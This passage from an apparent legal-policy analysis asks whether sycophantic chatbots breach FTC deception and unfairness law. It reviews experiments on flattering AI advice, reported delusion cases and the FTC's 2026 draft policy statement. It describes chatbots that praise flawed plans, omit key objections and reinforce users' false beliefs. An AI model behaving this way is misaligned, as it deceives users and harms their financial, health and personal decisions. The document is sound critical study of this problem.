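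The more flattering chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the gap with it was almost the same as with no chatbot. Flattery therefore affected choices by cancelling the benefit of a useful conversation. Whether that counts as harm depends on the baseline, because the flattered participants were no worse off on average than if they had decided alone, but they missed the corrections a less flattering chatbot would have prompted.

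Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the accompanying facts. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. But a user can learn from a flattering reply only if it also contains useful information, and the café chatbot mentions neither the rent nor the optimistic sales forecast.

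The results held for both financial and other decisions, and one task involved investing real money in a fund for a year. But the stakes were mostly a few dollars, the chats lasted about three minutes, and few participants probably cared much about their first inclination. The café user has spent months on the plan and is about to risk $40,000. They might discount praise less, or they might pay more attention to any objection, and the experiment can't show which.

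People seem to follow chatbots' personal advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. The experiment relied on self-reports and studied AI advice in general rather than flattering advice. *Tailored to you* also cites evidence that people are less willing to adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly.

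None of these experiments resembles the medication example. An ethics board is unlikely to approve a trial in which a chatbot encourages patients to stop treatment, so evidence on dangerous health decisions will probably have to come from records of real use. For now, the evidence for the third link is plausible but indirect.

### What users lose over time

A single conversation can't show whether the effects of flattery fade or build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes the longest of these experiments, which lasted three weeks. Researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot completed up to 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making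 a mistake, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

By the end of the experiment, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory rather than as a main test. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot instead of to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

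Several feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and showed no significant loss of intellectual humility. They also didn't rate themselves significantly further above the average person, whereas flattered participants in Rathje and colleagues' shorter experiments did. Their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of people who used the neutral or challenging chatbots.

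The social effect could still matter if it spread across hundreds of millions of users, as the researchers argue. But three weeks is too short to tell whether it grows, levels off or fades. A change of a fifth of a point in satisfaction is also much less serious than losing one's savings, a sister or one's health. None of the experiments described here measured a loss of that kind, so the fourth link has the weakest support. This gap will matter when a regulator has to prove that an unfair practice caused substantial injury.

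### Reports of delusions

The most serious allegations involve people who developed grandiose or frightening false beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported harms from flattering chatbots and links to five accounts of psychosis or distorted thinking. All five come from news outlets, magazines or commentary sites, and one, in *Wired*, questions whether most such cases are psychosis.

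A well-documented case can still prove that a chatbot reinforced a delusion at least once, which is enough to put a company on notice of the danger. The transcript, if it survives, shows what the chatbot endorsed and when the user's belief hardened. Medical records can show what illness followed, and relatives can describe how the person behaved before.

Cases can't show how often this happens, because journalists and doctors see the worst outcomes and nobody knows how many similar users were unharmed. Even a large number of cases would be hard to interpret. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If one in 5,000 of them developed a psychotic illness each year for unrelated reasons, that would be 200,000 people, many of whom would have discussed their delusions with the chatbot.

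A single case cannot show what caused a user's illness. Someone who is becoming unwell may sleep less, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy use may be a symptom. The chatbot could also make an existing illness worse without having started it. Batista and Griffiths offer a plausible mechanism, in which a user mistakes repeated agreement for fresh evidence, but they tested it on volunteers solving a number puzzle. A court considering one person's injury would examine that person's history in much more detail and apply the legal rules on causation.

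*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts about ChatGPT's flattery. Some writers described serious consequences, while others said that validation had helped them, including one who defended it while writing as a mental health professional. Because people choose whether to post, these accounts can't show whether harm or benefit is more common among users generally.

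### Why satisfied users are poor evidence of safety

Evidence that users like a chatbot and seldom complain is a weak defence for a company accused of harming them through flattery, because flattery tends to raise user ratings. The same defence would be reasonable for most other defects.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. In a separate test where a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. But participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also rated it less respectful than the others, although it was told to be respectful. Satisfaction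 with the ordinary and most flattering versions did not differ significantly, so a customer survey would not have revealed how much less reliable the flattering one was.

The participants were discussing opinions and never saw the accuracy test, so they did not knowingly choose wrong answers. They may also have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its disagreement, and the design can't separate the two. Either way, the ratings did not track reliability. They didn't track usefulness either, since another 198 people used the four versions to revise emails and the finished emails did not detectably differ in quality.

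In one of the studies that accompanied the three-week trial, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People seem to like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already quite flattering.

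Complaints have a different weakness. Users must first notice the problem and blame the chatbot for it. People can recognise flattery when they are looking for it. When Rehani and colleagues asked participants to rate chatbots for sycophancy, they rated the more flattering ones 2.32 standard deviations higher than the less flattering ones, a very large difference. But someone asking for advice is thinking about their own problem, and Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded flattering chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

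Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, observed novices make both mistakes when judging a chatbot's help with a machine-learning problem. One participant, who had the more flattering version, thought they had done badly because they had asked poor questions. Another had the less flattering version, which told them that their model was overfitting, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its training data. This participant still wrongly believed that the model could not be overfitting, and judged the chatbot unreliable. Complaints from these two participants would have made the flattering chatbot look like the better product.

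The example conversations would produce few complaints, because the café user may blame the location or the economy, and the user who cut off a sister may never learn that she would have apologised. Serious harm could therefore go mostly unreported, and even a large number of complaints wouldn't prove harm, since many people who complain about flattery have noticed it and are merely annoyed. To find out whether users are worse off, someone has to compare outcomes for similar people given flattering or candid advice. Companies are well placed to do this because they already run A/B tests. Georgetown Law suggests asking them whether they have tested flattering versions against less flattering ones, and what happened to user growth, retention and subscriptions. Those figures would show the benefit to the company, but the effects on users would have to be measured separately.

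## Whether flattering advice is deceptive

The FTC's test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement, usually called the Deception Statement. The research centre ICLE (the International Center for Law & Economics) quotes the test's three elements in comments to the agency. First, something the company says, leaves out or does must be likely to mislead consumers. Second, the FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service. The FTC does not have to show that the practice fooled any particular person, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes.

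A case against the company behind the café chatbot would need five premises:

1. The company conveys to users that its chatbot tries to give them the best answer it can.
2. The company has in fact tuned the chatbot towards answers that users approve of, at some cost to candour.
3. Reasonable users don't realise this, so they are likely to mistake praise for an assessment.
4. The difference is material, because users who knew about it would rely on the praise less or choose another product.
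5. Nothing the company tells users corrects the mistake.

### The FTC's draft on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC made a similar argument about political bias in its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), quotes the main passages. The FTC says that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to do what users ask and expect, within the limits of technology and resources, and that users therefore expect truthful answers. It argues that a company is likely to deceive users if it steers its system towards objectives they did not request and would not expect, unless it tells them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to slant its answers to factual questions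 to correct "historical injustices".

An executive order of December 2025 told the FTC to write the statement, mainly to challenge state AI laws. The FTC's announcement (2026) asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Applying the draft to flattery is therefore an inference. Detailed accounts such as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) and a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026) report no passage about sycophancy or keeping users engaged.

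*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article from another law firm, ZwillGen, says that the FTC's framing overlooks sycophancy. The FTC doesn't say whether a developer who trains a model to resist sycophancy is overriding the user's objectives or preventing inaccuracy.

The inference is still reasonable. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a critical submission from a think tank, quotes the FTC as condemning steering towards "unexpected objectives", a phrase that is not limited to politics. It also quotes the FTC's view that motive is irrelevant, "Whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else", which would cover a wish to keep users coming back. The FTC adds that people have learned to trust AI on health, finance and relationships, which are common subjects of flattering advice. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty,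 2026), by a former adviser to an FTC chair, lists other expectations that the same reasoning would protect, including the belief that a chatbot recommends products solely in the user's interests.

Moriarty also points out that the FTC's theory covers claims about a chatbot but not claims the chatbot makes. When the café chatbot falsely calls the plan carefully thought through, any violation would come from what the company led the user to believe about the advice, not from the false statement itself.

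The draft is not binding. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Many commenters object on free-speech grounds or because the FTC claims that some state laws are preempted. The most useful criticism based on deception law is *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026). Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees that undisclosed steering can deceive people and that motive is irrelevant, but objects that the FTC has assumed most of what it would have to prove.

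### Slogans and implied claims

Deception law doesn't cover puffery, meaning claims so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take them seriously. Sayyed considers much of the marketing that the FTC quotes to be puffery, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Courts have treated other lofty corporate language the same way. Szóka and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which a federal appeals court rejected a false-advertising claim over YouTube's stated belief that people should be able to speak freely.

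One line in the draft comes closer to a promise. Anthropic wrote that talking to Claude should be like talking to a brilliant friend who "will speak frankly to a person about their situation". Szóka and colleagues call this unmeasurable opinion too. They are right about "brilliant", but frankness is behaviour, and a paired test can show whether a chatbot's verdict changes when it is told who wrote the plan. A better defence for Anthropic would be that "should" makes the sentence an aspiration. The line also comes from a research article most customers have probably never seen.

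An enforcer could argue instead that a company's marketing as a whole implies candour. Citing a case against the food company Kraft, Sayyed explains that the FTC may rely on its own reading of an advertisement only when the implied claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of how consumers understood the advertisement. In the draft, the FTC attributes a single implied claim to the whole industry based on several companies' slogans. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to this in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), noting that xAI advertises Grok's answers as "unfiltered" while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", which are different promises. A case about flattery would be more convincing against one company, based on its own advertisements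 and how its product presents itself.

Deception is much harder to establish if the company has said nothing that suggests candour. Moriarty recalls *International Harvester*, in which FTC staff argued that merely offering a product for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The Commission refused to treat pure silence as deception, because doing so would expand the concept "virtually without limits". It allowed a claim of unfairness instead. An enforcer who argued that any chatbot that gives advice implicitly promises honest advice would be making much the same argument as the FTC staff.

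### Claims that someone can check

The FTC has an easier task when a company makes a specific claim. It challenged DoNotPay's claim that its "robot lawyer" chatbot could replace a human lawyer, and the case ended in a consent order in January 2025. Another consent order, in August 2025, settled allegations that Workado had misrepresented the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text.

Anyone can test claims like these by checking a detector's accuracy on texts whose origin is known, or by comparing a robot lawyer's documents with a lawyer's. The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for such a claim before making it, a rule known as substantiation. The FTC did not need to find out what objective either company had used to train its system, or to survey consumers about what a slogan implied. Sayyed accepts both cases as ordinary applications of deception law.

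An equivalent claim about flattery would be that a chatbot finds the flaws in users' business plans. The FTC could test an advertisement that made this claim by submitting plans with known flaws, such as the café's missing rent, and counting how many the chatbot mentions. It could then repeat the test with the user describing each plan as a competitor's. If the chatbot found the flaws only in the supposed competitor's plans, the advertisement would be misleading about how well it checks users' own plans, which is what people would buy it to do.

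### What a promise to reduce sycophancy would add

If a company had published a promise, the enforcer would not have to infer one. The promise would also help to show materiality, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material, since a company is unlikely to advertise a quality that it thinks customers don't care about. How much the promise helps depends on its wording. In the table, the first and third statements are real, and the other two are invented for comparison.

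| Statement | What would show it to be false | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Like an expert in your pocket" | Nothing definite | Puffery |
| "We are working to make our chatbot less sycophantic" | Records showing that nobody was | An aspiration, but deceptive if the company made no real effort |
| OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch | Launch records showing that it ignored a failed test | An express claim about procedure |
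| "Our chatbot gives the same verdict whoever wrote the work" | A paired test | An express claim about performance, which needs evidence in advance |

OpenAI's promise is about procedure, so the company could keep it and still sell a chatbot that flatters. It would break the promise only if it found serious sycophancy before a launch and did not treat that as a reason to stop. The earlier instruction in its published rules, "don't be sycophantic", was addressed to its models, but readers could reasonably take it to mean that the company checked whether they complied. In April 2025, none of the evaluations that decided a launch checked for this. An enforcer would still have to show that consumers saw the rules or heard about them. ICLE accepts that published policies could in principle mislead consumers, and says express claims are most likely to qualify when they appear in advertising.

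A promise to reduce sycophancy can also help the company, because the company has admitted that some remains, and a customer who read the admission would be harder to mislead. Szóka and colleagues add that the presumption of materiality rests on a company's free decision to advertise, so it would not cover statements made under government pressure. Liability could also discourage companies from promising anything. ICLE warns that broad enforcement may lead AI providers to tell consumers less, and a company that published no sycophancy results would give an enforcer fewer statements to disprove.

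### Design choice or by-product

The FTC's draft doesn't treat hallucinations as deceptive when they result from the limits of the technology, although a company could still deceive people about how often they happen. The draft is aimed at a company that designs its system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". A company accused of designing its chatbot to flatter users would reply that the flattery is also a technical limitation.

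The reply has some support. Yang and colleagues found that small models already showed most of their sycophancy before preference training, and a developer can train on people's ratings without wanting flattery. If the flattery is accidental, the company can still truthfully say that it aims to give the best answer, even if it sometimes fails.

The April 2025 update is harder for OpenAI to defend. The company chose to reward the model for users' approval, though it did not set out to produce flattery. If an investigator could prove The Decoder's account of why management overrode the internal warning, it would closely fit the FTC's wording, and return visits would be the other objective.

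If a chatbot's flattery began as an accident, but the company has since measured it and left an easy remedy unused, the company can no longer plausibly blame the technology. Such remedies seem to exist, since an instruction to put accuracy first reduced flattery in every model that Pulipaka and colleagues tested. The instruction also made the models' replies colder, so a company could say it had weighed candour against warmth. The FTC permits some weighing of this kind. In a passage that Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, it says users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against succinctness, clarity and relevance. But the defence would be weaker if the company knew of a remedy that preserved most of the warmth, as a longer instruction did in Pulipaka and colleagues' study.

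ZwillGen doubts that anyone can separate a model's technical limits from its developer's choices. Developers decide how readily a model guesses instead of expressing uncertainty, so hallucination rates are partly a choice. There is also no natural, unsteered model to use as a baseline for judging an output worse. For flattery, though, the baseline can be the same model's assessment of the same plan when nothing in the prompt identifies the plan as the user's. That assessment shows how the model would have responded without a user to please.

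For many claims, the distinction will not decide the case, because deception doesn't require intent. Sayyed writes that companies are liable for the "mismatch between representations and reality", whatever design choice caused it. Even accidental flattery makes "you will get frank advice" false, although "we aim to give you the best answer" is still true. The exemption therefore gives little help to a company that advertises how its chatbot behaves. If the company's own tests show that the chatbot flatters and it keeps advertising frankness, it has almost none of the excuses the FTC's draft would allow.

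### What users understand

In the draft, the FTC's main evidence about users is a figure from a Forbes column on Anthropic's research. The column reported that 8.7% of users check the facts and claims that matter in their conversations with Claude. The FTC infers that more than 90% accept answers without checking. Sayyed objects that the figure may show that people rely on the system, but not what they think it was trained to do. Users might expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone, and rely on it anyway. Szóka and colleagues suggest that users who don't check may just be busy or lazy.

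The FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believe, but in other cases it needs evidence. In *Leonard Porter*, which Sayyed cites, the FTC needed evidence before it could conclude that buyers of unmarked goods in Alaska believed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Similarly, the FTC might need evidence of what users believe when a chatbot offers opinions without explaining how it forms them.

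An enforcer would start with better evidence about flattery than the FTC has offered about ideology. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments regarded flattering chatbots as unbiased, and those in Shi and colleagues' study often missed flattery or took it for normal manners. However, Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that frequent users expect some flattery and discount it. If most users do that, a court might conclude that a reasonable consumer isn't misled. But users who expect compliments may not expect the chatbot to leave out the rent, and those who discount the praise may still believe that they have heard the main objections.

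None of these studies measured what a particular company's marketing led people to expect. An enforcer could find out with a copy test, a survey in which some people see the real advertisements, others see a neutral description of the product, and both groups say what they think the chatbot does when a user shows it a plan. If the people who saw the advertisements were more likely to expect a candid assessment, the marketing probably conveys one. If both groups expected it equally, the belief came from somewhere else, and the enforcer would again have to argue that the company's silence was deceptive. Courts accept this sort of evidence. In the *ECM BioFilms* case, which Sayyed cites, a federal appeals court in 2017 called consumer surveys a valid way to establish an implied claim.

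### Whether the difference is material

The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It presumes the same of implied claims only if the company intended them or they concern central characteristics such as performance, health or safety. For other implied claims, the Deception Statement says that the FTC will take "special caution" to make sure materiality exists. Sayyed criticises the FTC for presuming materiality across a whole industry, but accepts that an enforcer might well prove it, since people may care whether a system is answering their question or serving a hidden aim.

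The medication example is the easiest case. Szóka and colleagues, who oppose the draft, acknowledge that the FTC can presume an omission misleads consumers if it significantly involves health or safety. A user deciding whether to stop a prescribed drug would surely want to know that the chatbot tends to endorse whatever its users have decided.

A defendant could argue that flattery is immaterial because people like it. In one experiment, more than half of the participants chose to continue with a flattering chatbot over neutral and challenging ones. But those participants weren't told what they were choosing between, and a preference for agreeable conversation doesn't show that someone would knowingly accept unreliable advice about $40,000. The experiment on warning labels by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues helps the defendant more, because people who saw the warning remained about as sure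 of themselves as people who didn't. If the information doesn't change what people do, it may not be material. However, the study didn't test whether the warning would have led them to choose a different chatbot or cancel a subscription, and either would count as a material effect.

Sayyed also points to the FTC's assumption, in its Deception Statement, that the market will restrain false claims about products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate. The FTC looks closely at a practice involving such products before issuing a complaint. Chatbots are cheap and people use them constantly. Szóka and colleagues say that dissatisfied users can compare several services' answers. Comparing answers can expose a wrong date, but a user who doesn't suspect flattery has little reason to seek a second opinion, and several chatbots may praise the same bad plan. Sayyed concedes that some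 outputs are harder to evaluate than others. Advice is among the hardest, because its quality may not become clear until months after the user has acted on it.

### Advice with no single right answer

The FTC's draft assumes that there is a best answer and that a company can steer its system away from it. Sayyed replies that requests for advice about a marriage, or for a judgement on a contested historical question, have no best answer that the FTC could establish as fact. ZwillGen illustrates the difficulty by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three listed Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while the other two added Henry Ford, and neither list is wrong. Sayyed would limit the FTC to verifiable claims, such as that a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources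 it named.

This objection would defeat a case that depended on proving the chatbot's advice wrong. A case about flattery can do without that proof, because the alleged deception concerns how the chatbot arrives at its advice. Suppose a wine critic tells every winemaker at a fair that theirs is the best bottle there. Nobody can prove which bottle is best, but the critic's opinions are plainly not assessments of the wine. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues did not need to know how good a text was to find that assistants praised it more if the user claimed to have written it.

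The Deception Statement allows this argument. It generally exempts opinions that a company states correctly, but an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis. A chatbot may not hold opinions, so the exception for a misrepresented basis is more useful. If a company presents its chatbot's verdicts as assessments of the user's work, but they depend heavily on whose work it is, the company has misrepresented their basis. The company's claim is also verifiable, and Sayyed would still let the FTC pursue claims of that kind.

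A good adviser speaks differently to a nervous beginner and a seasoned investor, and may recommend different things because their circumstances differ. An enforcer would therefore have to compare only the chatbot's verdicts, using pairs of questions that are alike in every relevant way except whose plan it is.

### The café and the poem

In the café example, the outcome depends mainly on the company's marketing. If the company advertises its chatbot as a source of honest feedback for small businesses, that claim is express and concerns the product's performance, so the FTC can presume that it is material. Paired tests could show whether the chatbot usually overlooks flaws in its users' own plans. The enforcer could also point to the rent, because any competent reader would notice that it disappears from the plan after the first year. Unless the company had disclosed the chatbot's tendency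 to overlook flaws, the case would be strong and fairly close to Workado's.

If the company advertises the chatbot only as a helpful assistant for everyday questions, the case is much weaker. The FTC would need survey evidence that users take this to include candid assessments, and would have to persuade a court that the claim is more than puffery. Under either kind of marketing, it would also have to show that the chatbot regularly gives flattering advice, since the café user's conversation may have been an isolated error.

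Flattery about the birthday poem would almost certainly not support a case by itself. Whether the poem is moving is a matter of taste, the user may have wanted kindness more than criticism, and knowing about the flattery would probably not change what the user did. This could change if a company marketed a subscription for honest critiques of writing, because customers would be paying for candour and would not get it if the chatbot praised everything.

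Poems could still be useful as evidence in a case about something else. They are easy to test in large numbers, and the tester can keep the text identical while changing the stated author. If the chatbot consistently praised poems more when they were presented as the user's own, that would help to show that its verdicts depend on whether the user wrote the work. The enforcer would then have to show that the same thing happens with business plans, since a chatbot might flatter users about their poems but not about their business plans.

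### What disclosure would cure the deception

Under the draft, a company can avoid liability by telling users what its system prioritises. Arnold & Porter explain that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A sentence in the terms of service might not be enough, and a single notice might not be either if later marketing obscures it. According to PPC Land, the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users would otherwise expect. Sayyed thinks this part of the draft follows existing law.

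Companies' current warnings would probably fail. ICLE quotes the terms of several providers, including OpenAI's warning that outputs "may not always be accurate" and Anthropic's instruction to confirm them independently. These warnings are about errors in general, so users don't learn from them that a chatbot's mistakes tend to favour the user's own plans.

A better notice for the café user would appear beside the assessment and warn that the chatbot tends to favour its user's ideas and may leave out serious objections. Even that might not work, since the warning in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues did little to change people's views. The legal result would depend on why the notice failed. If users saw it and still took the reply for a neutral assessment, they would still be deceived. If they understood that the chatbot was flattering them and were swayed anyway, the company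 would have told them the truth, and there would be no deception for the law to correct.

Public Knowledge and its co-signatories suggest factual disclosures, such as system prompts or benchmark results. A system prompt would reveal an instruction to be agreeable, but not flattery that comes from training. Users would learn more from scores on a sycophancy benchmark, but the groups think current benchmarks are too flawed for the law to require them. They think benchmarks are better used to substantiate claims that companies choose to make.

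Asking users what they want may work better than warning them. Before assessing the café plan, the chatbot could offer a choice between encouragement and a critical review. The FTC accepts that a user may ask for output that puts accuracy second, for instance for entertainment, so praise would serve the user's objective if they chose encouragement. The encouragement would still need to avoid false assurances about the plan. If the critical review also left out the rent, labeling it critical would be an express false claim.

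Under deception law, a company could keep offering a flattering chatbot if it disclosed the flattery well enough. The law requires sellers to be truthful about what they sell, but it generally lets them sell a poor product to customers who know what they are getting.

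## Whether flattering advice is unfair

A company can tell the truth about its product and still break Section 5 if the product harms people in a way that the law treats as unfair. An enforcer would probably turn to unfairness if a company had disclosed its chatbot's flattery or had never promised candour. The enforcer would have to prove that the flattery injured users or was likely to. On the present evidence, that is harder than proving what users believed about the chatbot, which an unfairness claim does not require.

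### The three-part test

In 1964 the FTC listed three things it considered when deciding whether a practice was unfair: injury to consumers, violation of public policy, and unethical or unscrupulous conduct. In the 1970s, according to an FTC speech on the history of the doctrine, the agency began using unfairness to legislate against what it saw as violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The agency narrowed its approach in a 1980 letter to two senators, usually called the FTC's Unfairness Statement. Congress put the core of that letter into law in 1994, as section 45(n) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

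1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision. Under the Unfairness Statement, a policy that the FTC relies on heavily should come from a formal source, such as a statute or court decision, and be widely shared. One state's law against sycophantic chatbots would therefore add little to a case.

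### Which losses count as injury

Most unfairness cases involve lost money. The Unfairness Statement also covers unwarranted risks to health and safety, but it excludes trivial or speculative harm. Emotional and other subjective harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC's example is an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or beliefs. A footnote adds that emotional effects might count in an extreme case, if someone could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and cites for comparison the federal law against harassing late-night phone calls by debt collectors.

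The café user's loss of $40,000 would plainly count as substantial injury, and so would an illness caused by stopping a prescribed drug. The FTC would not have to wait for a patient to fall ill, because a practice need only be likely to cause such injury. The end of a user's relationship with a sister would ordinarily not count, however painful, unless the user also lost something tangible, such as a shared home.

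In cases about children, the FTC has gone beyond harm to money and physical health. In December 2022 it announced a settlement with Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, which it alleged had acted unfairly by switching on live voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. Wilson (2022), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, supported the claim, although she had often argued that the agency was exceeding its powers. She wrote that the default settings had exposed children to bullying and threats, and that strangers had coerced some of them into sharing sexual images. She also cited earlier FTC cases about digital stalking, revenge porn and insecure home cameras. In all these cases, a product left people open to abuse or intrusion by someone else. The injury is much less clear-cut when a chatbot user decides to stop speaking to a sister.

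Dependence on a chatbot is harder to classify. A growing preference for the chatbot over friends is subjective. Subscription fees and lost hours are easier to count, but users choose to spend that money and time. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, took a narrow view of such claims days before becoming the FTC's chairman, in a case about *Genshin Impact*, a video game that sells randomised prizes to players, many of them children. He wrote that no FTC precedent makes marketing unlawful for being "too enticing". He did not rule out a case over addictive activities aimed at children, such as virtual slot machines, but said it would need strong evidence on every part of the test. A claim that adults enjoy a flattering chatbot too much would be even weaker.

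### How small losses add up

In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), a federal appeals court considered losses spread across many people. From 2000 to 2006, Neovi ran Qchex, a website where registered users could create and send cheques. Neovi did not properly verify that users controlled the accounts they drew on, and fraudsters used the site to draw on other people's accounts. Neovi froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. These had produced cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all cheques drawn through the site.

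Nobody could say exactly how many of the cheques were fraudulent, but the court held that this proportion was enough to prove substantial injury. It also endorsed the Unfairness Statement's rule that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

Neovi argued that it had not caused the losses because its users had created the cheques. The court replied that a company can injure consumers through a practice that contributes to someone else's scheme, if the injury is a predictable result. The FTC did not have to prove that Neovi had deceived anyone or actually knew of the harm. By the same reasoning, the company behind the café chatbot could not escape liability merely because the user wrote the plan and spent the money.

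Flattery still raises a problem of causation that *Neovi* did not. The people whose accounts the fraudsters emptied had made no decision, whereas the café user might have opened the café without the chatbot's encouragement. The FTC would need evidence that flattery changes what users do.

The company could also point out that people who used the extra-flattering chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did about as well as those who decided alone. The FTC would have a good answer if it could show that people had consulted the chatbot instead of someone candid, because the flattery would then have left them worse off than having no chatbot at all.

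### A worked estimate

An invented example shows what an estimate of total injury would involve. Suppose that people have 50 million conversations a month with a chatbot about money, each concerning a separate decision. Flattery changes 1% of those decisions for the worse, and each changed decision costs the user $40 on average. The monthly loss is:

50,000,000 × 0.01 × $40 = $20 million

If flattery changes only 0.1% of the decisions, the loss falls to $2 million a month. For comparison, the cheques from frozen accounts in *Neovi* averaged about $5.6 million a month, although that is their face value, not what the victims finally lost. A court would probably consider even $2 million a month substantial, so the FTC's harder task would be to show that flattery causes any loss at all.

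| Number | Evidence it would need | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million conversations | The company's logs, with people checking a sample to see which conversations concern a real decision | A user may discuss one decision ten times |
| 1% of decisions changed | A trial that randomly gives users the ordinary chatbot or a less flattering one, then records what they do | The less flattering version may differ in other ways, such as warmth |
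| $40 average loss | Financial results for both groups, followed for long enough to see how the decisions turned out | A few very large losses or gains may dominate the average |

Measuring the percentage of decisions that flattering advice changes would require a very large trial. Suppose half of users would go ahead with their plans after candid advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point under flattering advice, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. To detect a rise of a tenth of a point, they would need about 3.9 million in each. Probably only the company could run a trial of that size.

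An average loss of $40 could mean that all 500,000 affected users lose $40 each, or that 500 of them lose $40,000 each and the rest lose nothing. The total is $20 million either way, but in the second case a survey of 1,000 affected users would include, on average, only one person with a large loss, and might easily include none. Some people whom the chatbot encourages will also start a business that succeeds, and a fair estimate would subtract their profits from the total loss.

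Courts don't demand a precise total of losses, but the judges in *Neovi* could rely on the company's database and frozen accounts. The experiments on flattery have not measured real financial losses. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) faced related difficulties in *Algorithmic UDAP* when they tried to turn the unfairness test into measurable criteria for lending algorithms. They found that existing guidance largely leaves open what counts as substantial injury from an algorithm's decisions and how to judge whether people could have avoided it.

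### Whether users could avoid the harm

The Unfairness Statement assumes that markets usually correct themselves, because consumers compare products and avoid the bad ones. The FTC intervenes when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to that process. The statement's examples include withholding critical information about a product's performance and promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. In *Neovi*, the court asked whether consumers had "a free and informed choice".

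Users often fail to notice flattery and rate flattering chatbots highly. Someone who compares two chatbots by how helpful they seem may therefore choose the less candid one, so shopping around could increase the harm.

An enforcer could cite the FTC's case against Amazon over children's in-app purchases. Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016) reports that the FTC sued in July 2014, and that in April 2016 a federal court found it unfair to bill account holders without their express informed consent. Amazon had argued that a reasonable customer would spot the risk and avoid it. An FTC staff post quotes the court's answer that most consumers didn't know in-app purchases existed when they were introduced, and could not be expected to look for them in apps labelled "FREE". Amazon displayed the words "In-App Purchasing", but in small type that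 did not look like a link.

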